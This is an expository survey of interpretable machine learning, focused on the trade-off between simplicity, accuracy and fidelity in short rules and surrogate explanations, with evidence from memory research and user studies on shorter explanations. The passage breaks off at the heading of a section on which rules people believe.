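# Short rules and low-dimensional explanations: what simplicity costs in accuracy and fidelity

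## What is meant by simplicity, accuracy and fidelity

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a case, called features, to guess something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay. Models that predict well often combine dozens of features in ways nobody can hold in mind. Interpretable machine learning tries to make such models easier to follow, and one of its oldest methods is to simplify them by using fewer features, fewer rules, or plain cut-offs in place of weighted sums. A simplified model may lose accuracy, meaning that it predicts worse than the original, and it may also lose fidelity, meaning that it misrepresents the original. The two losses need separate names because a short rule can predict almost as well as a model while badly misrepresenting it.

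*How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) gives two versions of a model that flags loans likely to default. The full version is a formula that multiplies 42 features together, each raised to its own power, such as total interest received to the power 1.19 and last payment to the power −0.85. The short version is a sentence that predicts default when interest received and the time since the last payment are high, when the total paid and the last payment are low, and so on through seven features. A loan officer could read it out over the telephone. But it drops 35 features, loses the weights of the rest by keeping only the sign of each power, and gives no number for "high". Its accuracy is how well it picks out the loans that default, and its fidelity is how well it picks out the same loans as the formula, so the two can differ.

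### Accuracy and fidelity

The original model $f$ and the short rule $g$ each predict the outcomes of $n$ cases, where case $i$ has features $x_i$ and true outcome $y_i$. The accuracy of $f$ or $g$ is the share of cases on which its prediction matches $y_i$. The fidelity of $g$ is the share on which its prediction matches that of $f$.

$$\text{accuracy}(g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)=y_i] \qquad\qquad \text{fidelity}(g,f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)=f(x_i)]$$

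The bracket equals 1 when the equality holds and 0 when it fails. The second formula does not use the true outcome, so an analyst can measure fidelity on loans whose outcomes are not yet known, and a rule can have perfect fidelity to a model that predicts very poorly.

Many models return a score rather than a yes or no, so "match" needs a looser meaning. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the formulas in use and gives a general one, which averages a chosen measure of the difference between two outputs over the inputs of interest. A lower number means a closer match. Lumadjeng and colleagues instead compare rankings using Kendall's tau, which checks, for every pair of loans, whether the formula and the short rule put the same loan at higher risk. Tau runs from 1 for identical order to −1 for reversed order, so it is easy to misread next to a percentage.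 If there are no ties, a tau of 0.85 means that the two agree on the order of 92.5% of pairs.

Simple percentages of correct or matching predictions also mislead when one outcome is rare. In one dataset that Lumadjeng and colleagues used, 0.17% of card transactions are fraudulent, so a rule that never flags anything is right 99.83% of the time. It would also agree almost perfectly with any model that seldom flags a transaction. For such data, they replace accuracy with the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks the rare cases at the top.

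Some of the literature uses a stricter definition of fidelity, under which an explanation should capture how the model reaches its output as well as what the output is. Most studies of short rules measure agreement on outputs, which is a weaker requirement. Subhash and colleagues found that researchers use different names for the same property, and use the same name, including "fidelity", for different properties.

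### Why accuracy does not fix fidelity

Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 yes/no cases and a short rule is right on 88 of them. The two could agree on as few as 78 cases or as many as 98, so their similar accuracy doesn't show that the rule is a near-copy of the model.

Because there are only two possible answers, the model and the rule agree when both are right and when both are wrong. Let $k$ be the number of cases that both get wrong. Then only the model is wrong on $10-k$ cases, and only the rule is wrong on $12-k$. They therefore disagree on $22-2k$ cases and agree on the other $78+2k$. Since $k$ can be anything from 0 to 10, they agree on between 78 and 98 of the 100 cases.

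| Both wrong | Only the model wrong | Only the rule wrong | Cases of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 78 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 88 |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 98 |

If the errors were independent, the expected overlap would be 1.2 cases and the expected agreement about 80, close to the bottom of the range. Higher agreement would require more shared mistakes, for instance because some cases are hard for any model. In general, for yes/no predictions with accuracies $a$ and $b$ that sum to at least 1, fidelity lies between $a+b-1$ and $1-|a-b|$.

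High fidelity keeps a rule's accuracy close to the model's. If a rule disagrees with the model on 5 cases in 100, their accuracy can differ by at most 5 points. The model here is right on 90 cases, so the rule would be right on between 85 and 95. High accuracy gives a much weaker guarantee of fidelity, and a perfectly accurate rule can mislead people about the model. A rule that was right on all 100 cases would agree with this model on only 90, and an auditor who relied on it to understand the model would miss all ten of the model's mistakes.

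### Deciding, or describing another model

How much this matters depends on what the simple model is for, as two examples from the same credit data show. The data come from a 2018 competition run by the Fair Isaac Corporation, which produces the main American consumer credit score, and cover about 10,000 applications for home-equity credit lines.

*AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an entry consisting of two rules with three conditions each. *TED* (2018) gives one of the rules, which classifies an applicant as a good risk if they have at least 23 satisfactory credit accounts, an external risk estimate of at least 70, and a revolving credit utilization figure of at most 63. The rules make the predictions themselves rather than explain another model's, so their fidelity is perfect by construction. The only loss is about two percentage points of accuracy, since the rules were right 72%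 of the time and the best model of any kind was right about 74% of the time.

A rule that looks much the same can describe a model's predictions instead. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) gives an applicant whom a larger model has rated high-risk the rule that, for all 700 people with a risk estimate below 63 and revolving use above 73, the larger model predicts a high risk of default. This rule would still be true if half of those 700 people had repaid, because the error would be in the model's predictions and not in the rule's description of them. A later version of the work, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), formally requires that no previous case satisfy the rule and receive a different prediction from the model. The rule therefore has perfect fidelity, but only for the past applicants it covers,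 roughly 7% of the total. A new applicant who meets both conditions could in principle receive a different prediction. Such rules report a pattern in the model's outputs and, as the 2018 paper acknowledges, do not explain its computations.

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to the predictions of a complex one in order to explain it. Some surrogates try to cover every input, and others, like those of the popular method LIME, cover only the neighbourhood of a single case. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) point out in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* that a surrogate's fidelity has to be checked because it is an approximation, whereas the philosophers and psychologists who study what makes an explanation good generally assume that the explanation is true.

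The two uses are easy to confuse. *TED* reports a classifier with 99.2% accuracy on the same credit data, on which the best competitors reached about 74%. The researchers needed labels that never contradicted the explanations, so they changed every recorded outcome that disagreed with the two three-condition rules. "Accuracy" then measured how well the classifier reproduced the rules. *TED* discloses this step and acknowledges that the figures may be artificially high. Someone who saw only the percentage would still think it measured how well the classifier predicted repayment.

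### Counting the size of an explanation

Explanation size is a count of what the reader must take in, and the unit depends on the kind of model. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (2014) follows common conventions, counting coefficients for a linear formula, leaves for a decision tree, and rules for a rule-based model. Sizes in different units cannot be converted into one another. The two credit rules above have size 2 if one counts rules and size 6 if one counts conditions, and a single rule with 42 conditions would have size 1 if one counts rules.

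Rules also differ in how easily a reader can understand each one on its own. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the prediction. Its fifth rule applies only if its own condition holds and none of the first four rules applied, so it is more complex than its length suggests. In a rule set, also called a decision set, the rules have no order and a reader can understand each one without the others. However, one case can trigger two rules with opposite predictions, so a rule set needs a way of resolving such conflicts that is fixed in advance.

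These counts all describe the whole model, but a rejected applicant cares about one decision. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures size per decision, by counting how many features must be swapped between the real applicant and a reference applicant with typical values before the prediction flips. Someone with no credit history may need only one swap, however many features the model contains. In the paper's example, the applicant rents, has a high-school education and wants more than $10,000, while the reference applicant has a mortgage, a bachelor's degree and a loan of $5,000–10,000. Giving the reference applicant the larger loan is enough for the model to predict high risk, so the size is 1. Starting from the real applicant, two features must move to typical values before the predicted risk falls, so the size is 2. The size of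 a single decision can therefore depend on whether we count the features that were enough to cause the rejection or those that would have to change to reverse it.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tie an explanation's size to its fidelity. Their "effective complexity" is the smallest number of top-ranked features that must be held fixed to keep the average change in the model's prediction below a chosen tolerance as the other features vary. A looser tolerance allows a smaller explanation, so on this view a reported size is incomplete without the tolerance.

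Researchers would like to measure simplicity by mental effort. Subhash and colleagues define the compactness of an explanation this way, but they observe that the formulas in use measure its size.

### Few features, or single-feature thresholds

"Simple" covers two easily confused restrictions on the features. An axis-aligned projection is a view of the data that keeps only a few of the original features, without combining them, such as a scatter plot of income against debt. Within that view, the boundary between "repays" and "defaults" can have any shape. A single-feature threshold is a test that compares one original feature with a number, such as "age over 50". Thresholds restrict the shape of the boundary, but a long chain of them can use any number of features.

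Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debt exceeds half their income. A plot of debt against income shows this policy completely, but no threshold on either feature alone reproduces it, because the acceptable debt rises with income. A boundary that depends on a weighted combination of features, like this one, is called an oblique boundary. (The 42-feature loan formula has one too, since taking logarithms turns its product into a weighted sum.) Single-feature thresholds can only approximate a slanted line with steps. If cases are spread evenly over a square and the true boundary is its diagonal, the best single threshold misclassifies a quarter of them. Dividing the square into $m$ equal vertical strips, each with its own threshold at the mid-height of the line in that strip, reduces the error to $1/(4m)$. Reaching 1% this way takes 25 strips, or 50 leaves in a decision tree, even though the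 problem still has only two features.

### Putting a price on size

Most methods that enforce shortness solve some version of one problem. Among all candidate rules $g$, find the one that minimises

$$\text{loss}(g)+\lambda\cdot\text{size}(g).$$

The loss may count disagreements with the true outcomes, when the goal is an accurate simple model, or with another model, when the goal is a faithful surrogate. The weight $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of size, so adding a rule improves the objective only if it reduces the loss by more than $\lambda$. The same form of objective can penalize properties other than length. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for models that learn several related tasks, with a penalty that enforces shared structure between them.

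Suppose the best rule lists of length 1, 2, 4, 5 and 12 make 20, 14, 13, 12 and 10 errors on 100 cases, and we select the list with the smallest sum of errors and a penalty of $\lambda$ per rule. When $\lambda$ is zero, this selects the list of 12. That list has seven more rules than the list of 5 but makes only two fewer errors, so the list of 5 is selected once $\lambda$ passes about 0.29. The list of 2 is selected above 0.67, and the single rule above 6. Raising $\lambda$ therefore gives shorter, less accurate lists. No value of $\lambda$ selects the list of 4, although no list of its length or shorter makes fewer errors. To find it, one has to minimise the loss over lists of at most four rules, so the choice between a penalty and a cap can change the answer.

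Removing the penalty for complexity does not always produce the largest possible model. In *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification*, the most accurate scoring model for a bankruptcy dataset used three of the six available features. The method that produced it restricts the model's weights to a fixed set of values.

The choice of $\lambda$ is mostly a matter of taste, or of what readers will tolerate. An old principle, minimum description length, removes this choice. As *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes it, the principle adds the length of a description of the model to the length of a description of the data given the model. Both lengths are in the same unit, so no $\lambda$ is needed to weigh one against the other. The principle selects a model that compresses well, which may not be the one a person would find easiest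 to read.

### Where the terms came from

Researchers have wanted short, readable results since the field began. Michalski (1983), in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, proposed a comprehensibility postulate, under which a learning program's results should resemble the descriptions a human expert might produce from the same data. He also argued that a program needs some preference among the unlimited hypotheses that fit its data, and that this preference is typically for simplicity. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, trace the later history. In 1988 Michie reserved his highest grade of machine learning for systems whose output teaches users to perform better than they would by studying the data alone. Neural networks then made the problem more pressing because they gave no readable account of what they had learned. Towell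 and Shavlik extracted "M-of-N" rules from them in 1993 (the rule applies if at least, or exactly, M of N listed conditions hold), and Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees in 1995. Subhash and colleagues trace the loss-based definition of fidelity to this 1995 work. Bohanec and Bratko had written in 1994 of "trading accuracy for simplicity" when pruning decision trees, but they started from a complex definition that they took to be correct and asked how well a smaller one matched it, which is closer to what fidelity means here. By 1995 Van de Merckt and Decaestecker were proposing systems with two layers, one to perform the task and the other to give a comprehensible and approximately correct description of the first.

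## Limits of human memory and rule learning

Designers of short explanations often appeal to the limits of human memory. In *Explanation Groves*, Szepannek (2025) presents a way to summarise a complex model in a chosen number of if-then rules. He argues that an explanation must not be too complex because working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, has limited capacity. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) treat shortness as necessary for interpretability because people can read and remember only so much text. The psychological research behind these statements is narrower than they suggest. Some studies measure how much a person can keep in mind at once, and others measure which rules people learn easily from examples.

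### Seven items, or four chunks

The number seven comes from Miller's (1956) *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, which reviews two groups of experiments. In one, people hear a single tone and say which of several known tones it is. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they made many mistakes with fourteen. Overall, they did about as well as someone who can tell six pitches apart without error. In the other group, people hear a list and repeat it. They can repeat about seven items for many kinds of material.

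Miller argued that the limit on memory differs in kind from the limit in the tone task, which is on the amount of information. He measured information in bits (one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely alternatives). Seven decimal digits carry about 23 bits and a random English word about 10, so if memory had the same kind of limit, someone who can repeat seven digits should be able to repeat only two or three words. Hayes tested this by reading lists aloud at one item per second. People recalled about nine binary digits or five words, so the number of items mattered far more than the information in each. Miller called these items chunks.

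People can also enlarge their chunks. Sidney Smith taught volunteers to regroup strings of zeros and ones, for instance by renaming each group of three as a digit from 0 to 7, and all of them could then repeat longer strings. After long practice, Smith himself could repeat about 40 binary digits, compared with the usual nine. Miller suspected that the recurrence of seven across experiments was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". His paper is therefore a weak basis for any rule that an explanation should have at most seven parts.

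Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, examined how many chunks people can hold in short-term memory when they cannot group items into larger chunks or silently rehearse them. Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve chunks to most people at first sight, but four to someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. Experimenters can prevent grouping and rehearsal, for example by showing too many items too briefly or by making participants repeat a single word aloud throughout. Under such conditions, people hold three to five chunks on average, with individuals ranging from two to six.

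Even the figure of four is an average over different materials. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of about eight for digits, nearly six for concrete words, four to five for colours, and between one and two for shaded cubes. These experiments did not test memory for conditions such as "revolving credit utilization of at most 63", so the span for rules could differ again. In *Dispelling the magic*, a reply to Cowan, Taatgen objected that a theory of memory should explain the limited capacity for unrelated things, and that psychologists should not use this limit as an explanation in its own right.

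One result in Miller's review is a reason not to cut too many features. Pollack and Ficks played tones that varied in six ways, including pitch, loudness and duration, and asked listeners to rate each feature separately. The ratings conveyed 7.2 bits of information, enough to separate about 150 kinds of tone, compared with 2.5 bits for pitch alone. Listeners judged each feature less accurately than they would have alone, but the six rough judgments together conveyed more information than one careful judgment. If this carries over to explanations, several features with coarse categories may suit readers better than one feature with fine gradations. However, the listeners did not have to combine their ratings, and most models combine features.

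### How many variables people can relate

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, directly tested people's ability to combine variables. They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another, because a person cannot understand an interaction by studying the variables one at a time. For example, if extra debt raises the risk of default more for people with low incomes than for those with high incomes, debt and income have a two-way interaction. If the size of that difference also depends on age, the interaction is three-way.

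Thirty academics saw bar graphs of invented variables, a kind of data they were used to, and completed sentences describing the interactions. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the experiment, reports that they said things like "I kept losing information" after the harder problems. The researchers concluded that people can process a structure defined on at most about four variables. The sample was small and the task unusual, but since the participants had relevant training, a typical reader of a model explanation would probably do no better.

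Other work on the same theory puts the limit lower in children. According to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*, most two-year-olds can relate two entities in a single decision, most five-year-olds can relate three, and young adults can relate four.

### Which categories people learn easily

Category learning experiments test which rules people can find from examples. *Comparing methods of category learning* (Morgan and Johansen, 2020) describes and partly repeats the classic study, by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961). The task divides eight objects into two groups of four. The objects differ in colour, shape and size, with two possible values for each. There are only six ways to divide them if relabelled versions count as the same. Participants see one object at a time, guess its group and are then told the right answer.

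In Type I, one feature determines the group, so all squares belong to group A and all triangles to group B. In Type II, two features determine the group, so white squares and black triangles belong to A, while black squares and white triangles belong to B. In Types III, IV and V, sorting by one feature places six of the eight objects correctly and leaves two exceptions. In Type VI, changing any single feature moves an object to the other group, so all three features are needed to classify any object. Shepard and colleagues found that Type I was the easiest to learn, followed by Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally Type VI.

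They concluded that difficulty reflects the complexity of the rule a learner needs. Feldman (2000) proposed more precisely that difficulty rises with the length of the shortest logical description of a category, and tested this on a wider range of categories. The length is the number of times a formula made of "and", "or" and "not" mentions a feature. For example, "white and square, or black and triangle" has a length of 4. The table gives the exact minimum for each type.

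| Type | Features needed | Objects sorted correctly by the best single feature | Shortest description | Observed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 8 of 8 | 1 | easiest |
| II | 2 | 4 of 8 | 4 | second |
| III | 3 | 6 of 8 | 4 | joint third |
| IV | 3 | 6 of 8 | 5 | joint third |
| V | 3 | 6 of 8 | 6 | joint third |
| VI | 3 | 4 of 8 | 10 | hardest |

Description length correctly identifies the easiest and hardest types but gives Types II and III the same score, although people found Type II easier. Feldman simplified his formulas by an approximate method and counted 6 for each of Types III, IV and V, which fits the observed order better than the true minimum does. The number of features needed differs between Types II and III but is the same for Types III to VI. Both counts seem to affect difficulty. Type II also shows that a category can be fairly easy to learn in full even when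 no single-feature rule for it is better than guessing.

Many repetitions of the study have fairly reliably reproduced the two ends of the order, but not the middle. When Nosofsky and Palmeri used features that people cannot easily attend to separately, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour, Type II became harder than Types III and IV. Needing only two features apparently helps when people can pick out those two and ignore the third.

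People may also learn a rule more easily when its features are easy to put into words. Morgan and Johansen gave 120 students 320 training trials each with drawings of rocket ships that differed in wing width, stripe length and booster size. The students learned only Type I well, and those who sorted the ships into groups did worse on Types II, V and VI than participants in an earlier replication with stimuli closer to the originals. Morgan and Johansen suggest that the classic objects are unusually well suited to compact verbal rules. "Large black triangle" takes fewer words than "ship with narrow wings, a long stripe and a small booster." Similarly, an explanation that uses column names from a database could be harder to learn than one with the same number of conditions in familiar terms.

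### Boundaries that people can put into words

The features in those experiments had only two values each, so the experiments did not address slanted boundaries. Ashby, Maddox and their colleagues studied features that vary continuously. In a typical experiment, participants sort lines that differ in length and tilt, and get feedback after each answer. For some participants, the boundary between the groups is a threshold on a single feature, so that long lines belong to one group and short lines to the other, whatever their tilt. For others, the boundary is slanted, so the right answer depends on both length and tilt.

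People can learn to sort lines by either a threshold or an oblique boundary, but they usually can't state the oblique boundary, even when they sort the lines well. Length and tilt have different units, so "longer than it is steep" means little as an instruction. People who learn the threshold can usually state it. Ashby and Maddox attribute the difference to two learning systems, one that tests explicit rules in working memory and another that gradually associates what a person sees with a response. In support, Maddox, Ashby and Bohil reported in 2003 that delaying feedback by a few seconds harmed learning of oblique boundaries but had little effect on thresholds. Other psychologists argue that a single system could produce such results. For explanations, this dispute matters less than the observation that thresholds are much easier to put into words.

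This is the most direct psychological argument for axis-aligned explanations, which keep the original features separate. It supports single-feature thresholds more strongly than it supports plots of two original features, because the boundary in such a plot may still be slanted. But readers can see the boundary in the plot, so they don't have to put it into words.

The argument also has a gap, because these participants had to discover a boundary from examples, while the reader of an explanation is told where it is. A policy of refusing anyone whose debt exceeds half their income has an oblique boundary, yet one short sentence states it completely. The policy is easy to understand because debt and income are both amounts of money, and most lenders already think about the ratio between them. A formula that subtracts 1.3 times a utilization figure from 0.4 times a number of accounts doesn't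 match any familiar quantity. The case against mixing features therefore applies mainly to combinations that readers don't already have a concept for.

### From memory span to explanation length

Someone who reads a rule on a page does not need to memorise it. Cowan's estimate of about four chunks does not cover this case, because he excluded experiments in which the display stays visible while people respond, since they can look again and refill their memory. The estimate is more relevant to a loan officer who has to apply a rule from memory.

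Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of different lengths and tested them on a randomly chosen word. People made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly gave another word from the same list and very rarely one from outside it. They remembered the words but lost track of which went where. By analogy, the officer recalling a credit rule with three thresholds might remember all three numbers but attach them to the wrong features. The officer may not notice the error, because the rule still looks complete.

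Expertise makes it harder to justify any fixed limit on the number of conditions in a rule. Gobet and Simon, whose work Cowan cites, found that expert chess players use larger chunks than other players, but not more of them. "Revolving credit utilization" may be a single chunk for a loan officer and several for an applicant who has to work out what it means. Writers can also create chunks, for instance by defining "established borrower" as someone who meets three conditions and then using that phrase. Cowan expects a new chunk to hold at most about four parts, because a person must attend to all the parts at once to join them, but people can build larger chunks from smaller ones.

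A bigger problem for the argument from memory is that a reader may need to hold very little of a long explanation in mind at any one moment. Someone checking whether an applicant meets seven conditions joined by "and" can take them one at a time and stop at the first failure. Psychologists call this segmentation, and it works however many conditions there are. Szepannek's explanations allow it too. In his example with Boston house prices, one rule lowers the predicted price by about $3,300 where the crime rate is above 9.33, and each of the other rules also adjusts the price according to a single feature. He considers a version with more than 80 rules hard to interpret, and few people would want to read it. But no rule in it depends on any other, so the difficulty is the time and patience it takes, which experiments on memory span do not measure. The same objection applies to Suzuki and Wang's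 appeal to limited reading, since people read whole books while holding only a small part in mind at once.

These objections apply less to Halford and colleagues' result. The academics had the graphs in front of them, so they did not fail because they had to memorise the display. They had to relate several variables at once, in a task designed to be hard to split into steps. Readers of an explanation must do the same when the effect of one feature depends on the values of several others. So must readers of a rule list who want to know which people a late rule covers, but not those who apply the list from the top. The evidence therefore supports a limit of about three or four interacting conditions within one step, but does not show whether the number of steps is also limited.

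Exceeding that limit may reduce an explanation's fidelity as well as make it harder to follow. The University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, warned in its account of the study that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task that ignores some aspects, and may make a wrong decision as a result. A reader can simplify an explanation in the same way. If an applicant faces nine interacting conditions and remembers only "they want a high risk estimate", the applicant will use that version, and nobody has measured its fidelity. A designer who shortens the explanation beforehand can check what the shorter version gets wrong.

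Combining features into one number reduces the load but hides information. *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies Halford's theory to patients, uses the example of velocity. A dial that combines distance and time into a single quantity is enough for a driver who only wants to know the current speed. It doesn't show how speed would change with distance or time, and the driver needs the separate quantities to work that out. The debt-to-income ratio has the same drawback. Two applicants with a ratio of 0.6 both exceed a limit of 0.5, but to reach the limit, one who earns $40,000 must pay off $4,000 of debt and one who earns $80,000 must pay off $8,000. Original features are therefore the safer default when readers need to know what to change, even if a familiar combination would make the rule shorter.

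None of these experiments tested explanations of a model. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* also disputes the assumption that simpler rules are more interpretable.

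## Experiments on whether shorter explanations help people

Researchers test whether short explanations help by giving people explanations of different sizes and a task to do with them. They have mainly measured four outcomes: whether people can predict the model's output for a given input (forward simulation), how quickly they answer, whether they notice the model's errors, and whether they like or believe the explanation. Shortness can improve one of these without changing the others.

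*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* distinguishes comprehensibility from plausibility. One model is more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. A model that predicts that every loan applicant will repay is perfectly comprehensible, because nobody could misapply it, but few people would accept it as an explanation. Researchers can therefore measure understanding by counting mistakes, but not by asking people which explanation they prefer.

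### Applying rules quickly and correctly

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) were among the first to test whether smaller models are easier to use. They compared credit-scoring models presented as decision trees, rules and decision tables (grids that match combinations of conditions to outcomes). According to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, people answered less accurately, more slowly and less confidently when the models were larger, although the relationship was weaker in parts of the study. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) note in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* that people preferred the decision tables and answered more accurately with them. Huysmans and colleagues did not report whether their participants knew anything about credit, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the trouble with larger models.

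Lage and colleagues ran experiments to find out which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote rule sets by hand to resemble those that machine learning produces, and made them about aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Some rules said which foods an alien wanted in conditions such as "rainy" or "grumpy", and others said which medicines suited its symptoms. Participants did three kinds of task: choosing a recommendation that fitted the rules (forward simulation), checking whether a given recommendation fitted (verification), and saying whether changing one condition would change that answer (a counterfactual question).

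The researchers recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the results of 367. They excluded the others mainly for failing the practice questions. Each experiment varied one of three things: the size of the rule set (2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each outcome), the number of new concepts it introduced (1, 3 or 5), or the number of times it mentioned each condition (2 to 5). A new concept was a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules. The researchers either named it and defined it on a separate line, or wrote it out in full each time. The table shows how much longer people took to answer correctly.

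| Change to the rule set | Extra seconds, food | Extra seconds, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each outcome | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more mention of each condition | 0.9 | 1.9 |

On these estimates, a ten-line rule set takes 8 or 9 seconds longer to use than a two-line one, while going from one new concept to five adds about 24 seconds. After correction for the number of tests, both concept effects were statistically significant in both versions. The two length effects were significant only for medicine (the paper's text names food, but the reported p-values indicate medicine), and repetition was not significant in either version. Shortening a rule set by adding defined terms may therefore make it slower to use.

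The naming result is surprising because a defined phrase should turn several conditions into a single chunk. But each question was about a different alien, so nobody used a definition long enough for it to become familiar. Participants also had to look in one place for the rule and another for the definition. A loan officer who uses the phrase "established borrower" every day might well benefit from it.

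None of these changes significantly affected how often people answered correctly. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any extra difficulty probably made them slower instead of less accurate. In pilot studies, people under time pressure made many more mistakes, so long rule sets might cause errors when readers are in a hurry.

The kind of question had a larger effect than the length of the rules. In the length experiments, counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and the odds of a correct answer were 76% lower for medicine and 82% lower for food. Participants also rated counterfactual questions about one point harder on a five-point scale. Lengthening the rules from two lines to ten raised the difficulty rating by only about 0.4 points. This small preference for short rules may partly reflect pay, since people who finished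 sooner earned more per hour.

### Predicting what a model will say

The alien rules were the whole system, so applying them correctly was the same as predicting its output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) instead varied both the size of a model and whether people could see how it worked. Across four experiments, 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers estimated apartment prices, most with the help of a model's predictions. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw its weights and others only its predictions.

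The two-feature model adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracts $260,000, so it values an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet at $1,015,000. All participants saw all eight features of each apartment, whichever model they had. For the ten ordinary apartments in the main test, the two models made the same prediction once rounded to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model rather than how well it predicted.

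In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. Average error was clearly smallest among those who could see the two-feature model's weights and largest among those who could see all eight weights, who did worse even than people who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

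People may also learn a small model without trying to. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants who could see the model's two weights made price estimates closer to its predictions than other participants did, before seeing those predictions. The researchers suspected that they had learned the values of a bathroom and a square foot from earlier examples.

These participants saw all of a small model, which is different from seeing part of a large one. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) varied the soundness and completeness of explanations of a recommendation system. Soundness, which is close to fidelity, means that an explanation contains nothing but the truth. Completeness means that it contains the whole truth, so it concerns how much of the system the explanation covers. Lage and colleagues summarise this qualitative study as finding that completeness was important for people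 to form an accurate idea of how the system worked.

The two results are compatible. A lender could replace an eight-feature model with a two-feature model and show applicants both weights, or keep the larger model and describe only two of its features. Applicants would read about two features either way, but in the second case the other six would still affect decisions, and applicants could not predict when. The apartment experiments support replacing the model if the smaller one predicts as well, but they provide little evidence about leaving features out of an explanation.

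### Following the model, and noticing when it is wrong

Participants who saw the two-feature model's weights could simulate their model best, but they did not make better use of it. After seeing the model's prediction, every participant estimated the apartment's real price. On ordinary apartments, these participants' estimates were no closer to their model's predictions than the estimates of people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. In the first experiment, those who saw the two-feature model said they were slightly more confident in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, though their estimates didn't reflect this. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

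The third experiment, with about 1,000 people, checked this in another way. Participants gave an estimate $u_1$ before they knew anything about the model, then saw its prediction $m$ and gave a final estimate $u_2$. The researchers calculated how far each person had moved towards the model:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large hidden one.

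Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people would catch the model's errors. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so they invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model values it at $1,516,000, but would value the same apartment with one bathroom at $816,000. In both of the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this prediction less than people who could not. The number of features seemed to make little difference. Similarly, for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model estimated the price better than people who had a model.

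People who could see the flaw were worse at correcting for it. The researchers thought the displayed weights distracted them from the apartment's strange layout. They also suspected anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. Participants had to guess the model's prediction before estimating the price, so those who could simulate it well had just written down a number that was too high. In the third experiment, where people first made their own estimates, seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting errors.

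In the fourth experiment, the researchers separated the two explanations by removing the guessing step. They used only the two-feature model and warned half of the 800 participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights still corrected the model less than people who did not, so anchoring on their own guesses could not be the whole explanation. With the warning, the difference was no longer significant, so telling people that a case is unusual can prevent the problem. Shortening the explanation may not, because two weights are about as short as an explanation can be and they still distracted people from an obviously strange case.

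Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the flaw by reading the model's weights, which suggests that a small visible model helps analysts who look for errors in advance. Their participants were ordinary people who had to spot the error while making an estimate, and they worked with only one kind of model on one task. The result therefore doesn't justify hiding models in general.

Detailed explanations can also make people trust a system too much. Lage and colleagues describe a study of clinical decision support by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015), in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations prevented this overreliance, but so did giving no explanation, and both lowered trust.

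### Which rules people believe

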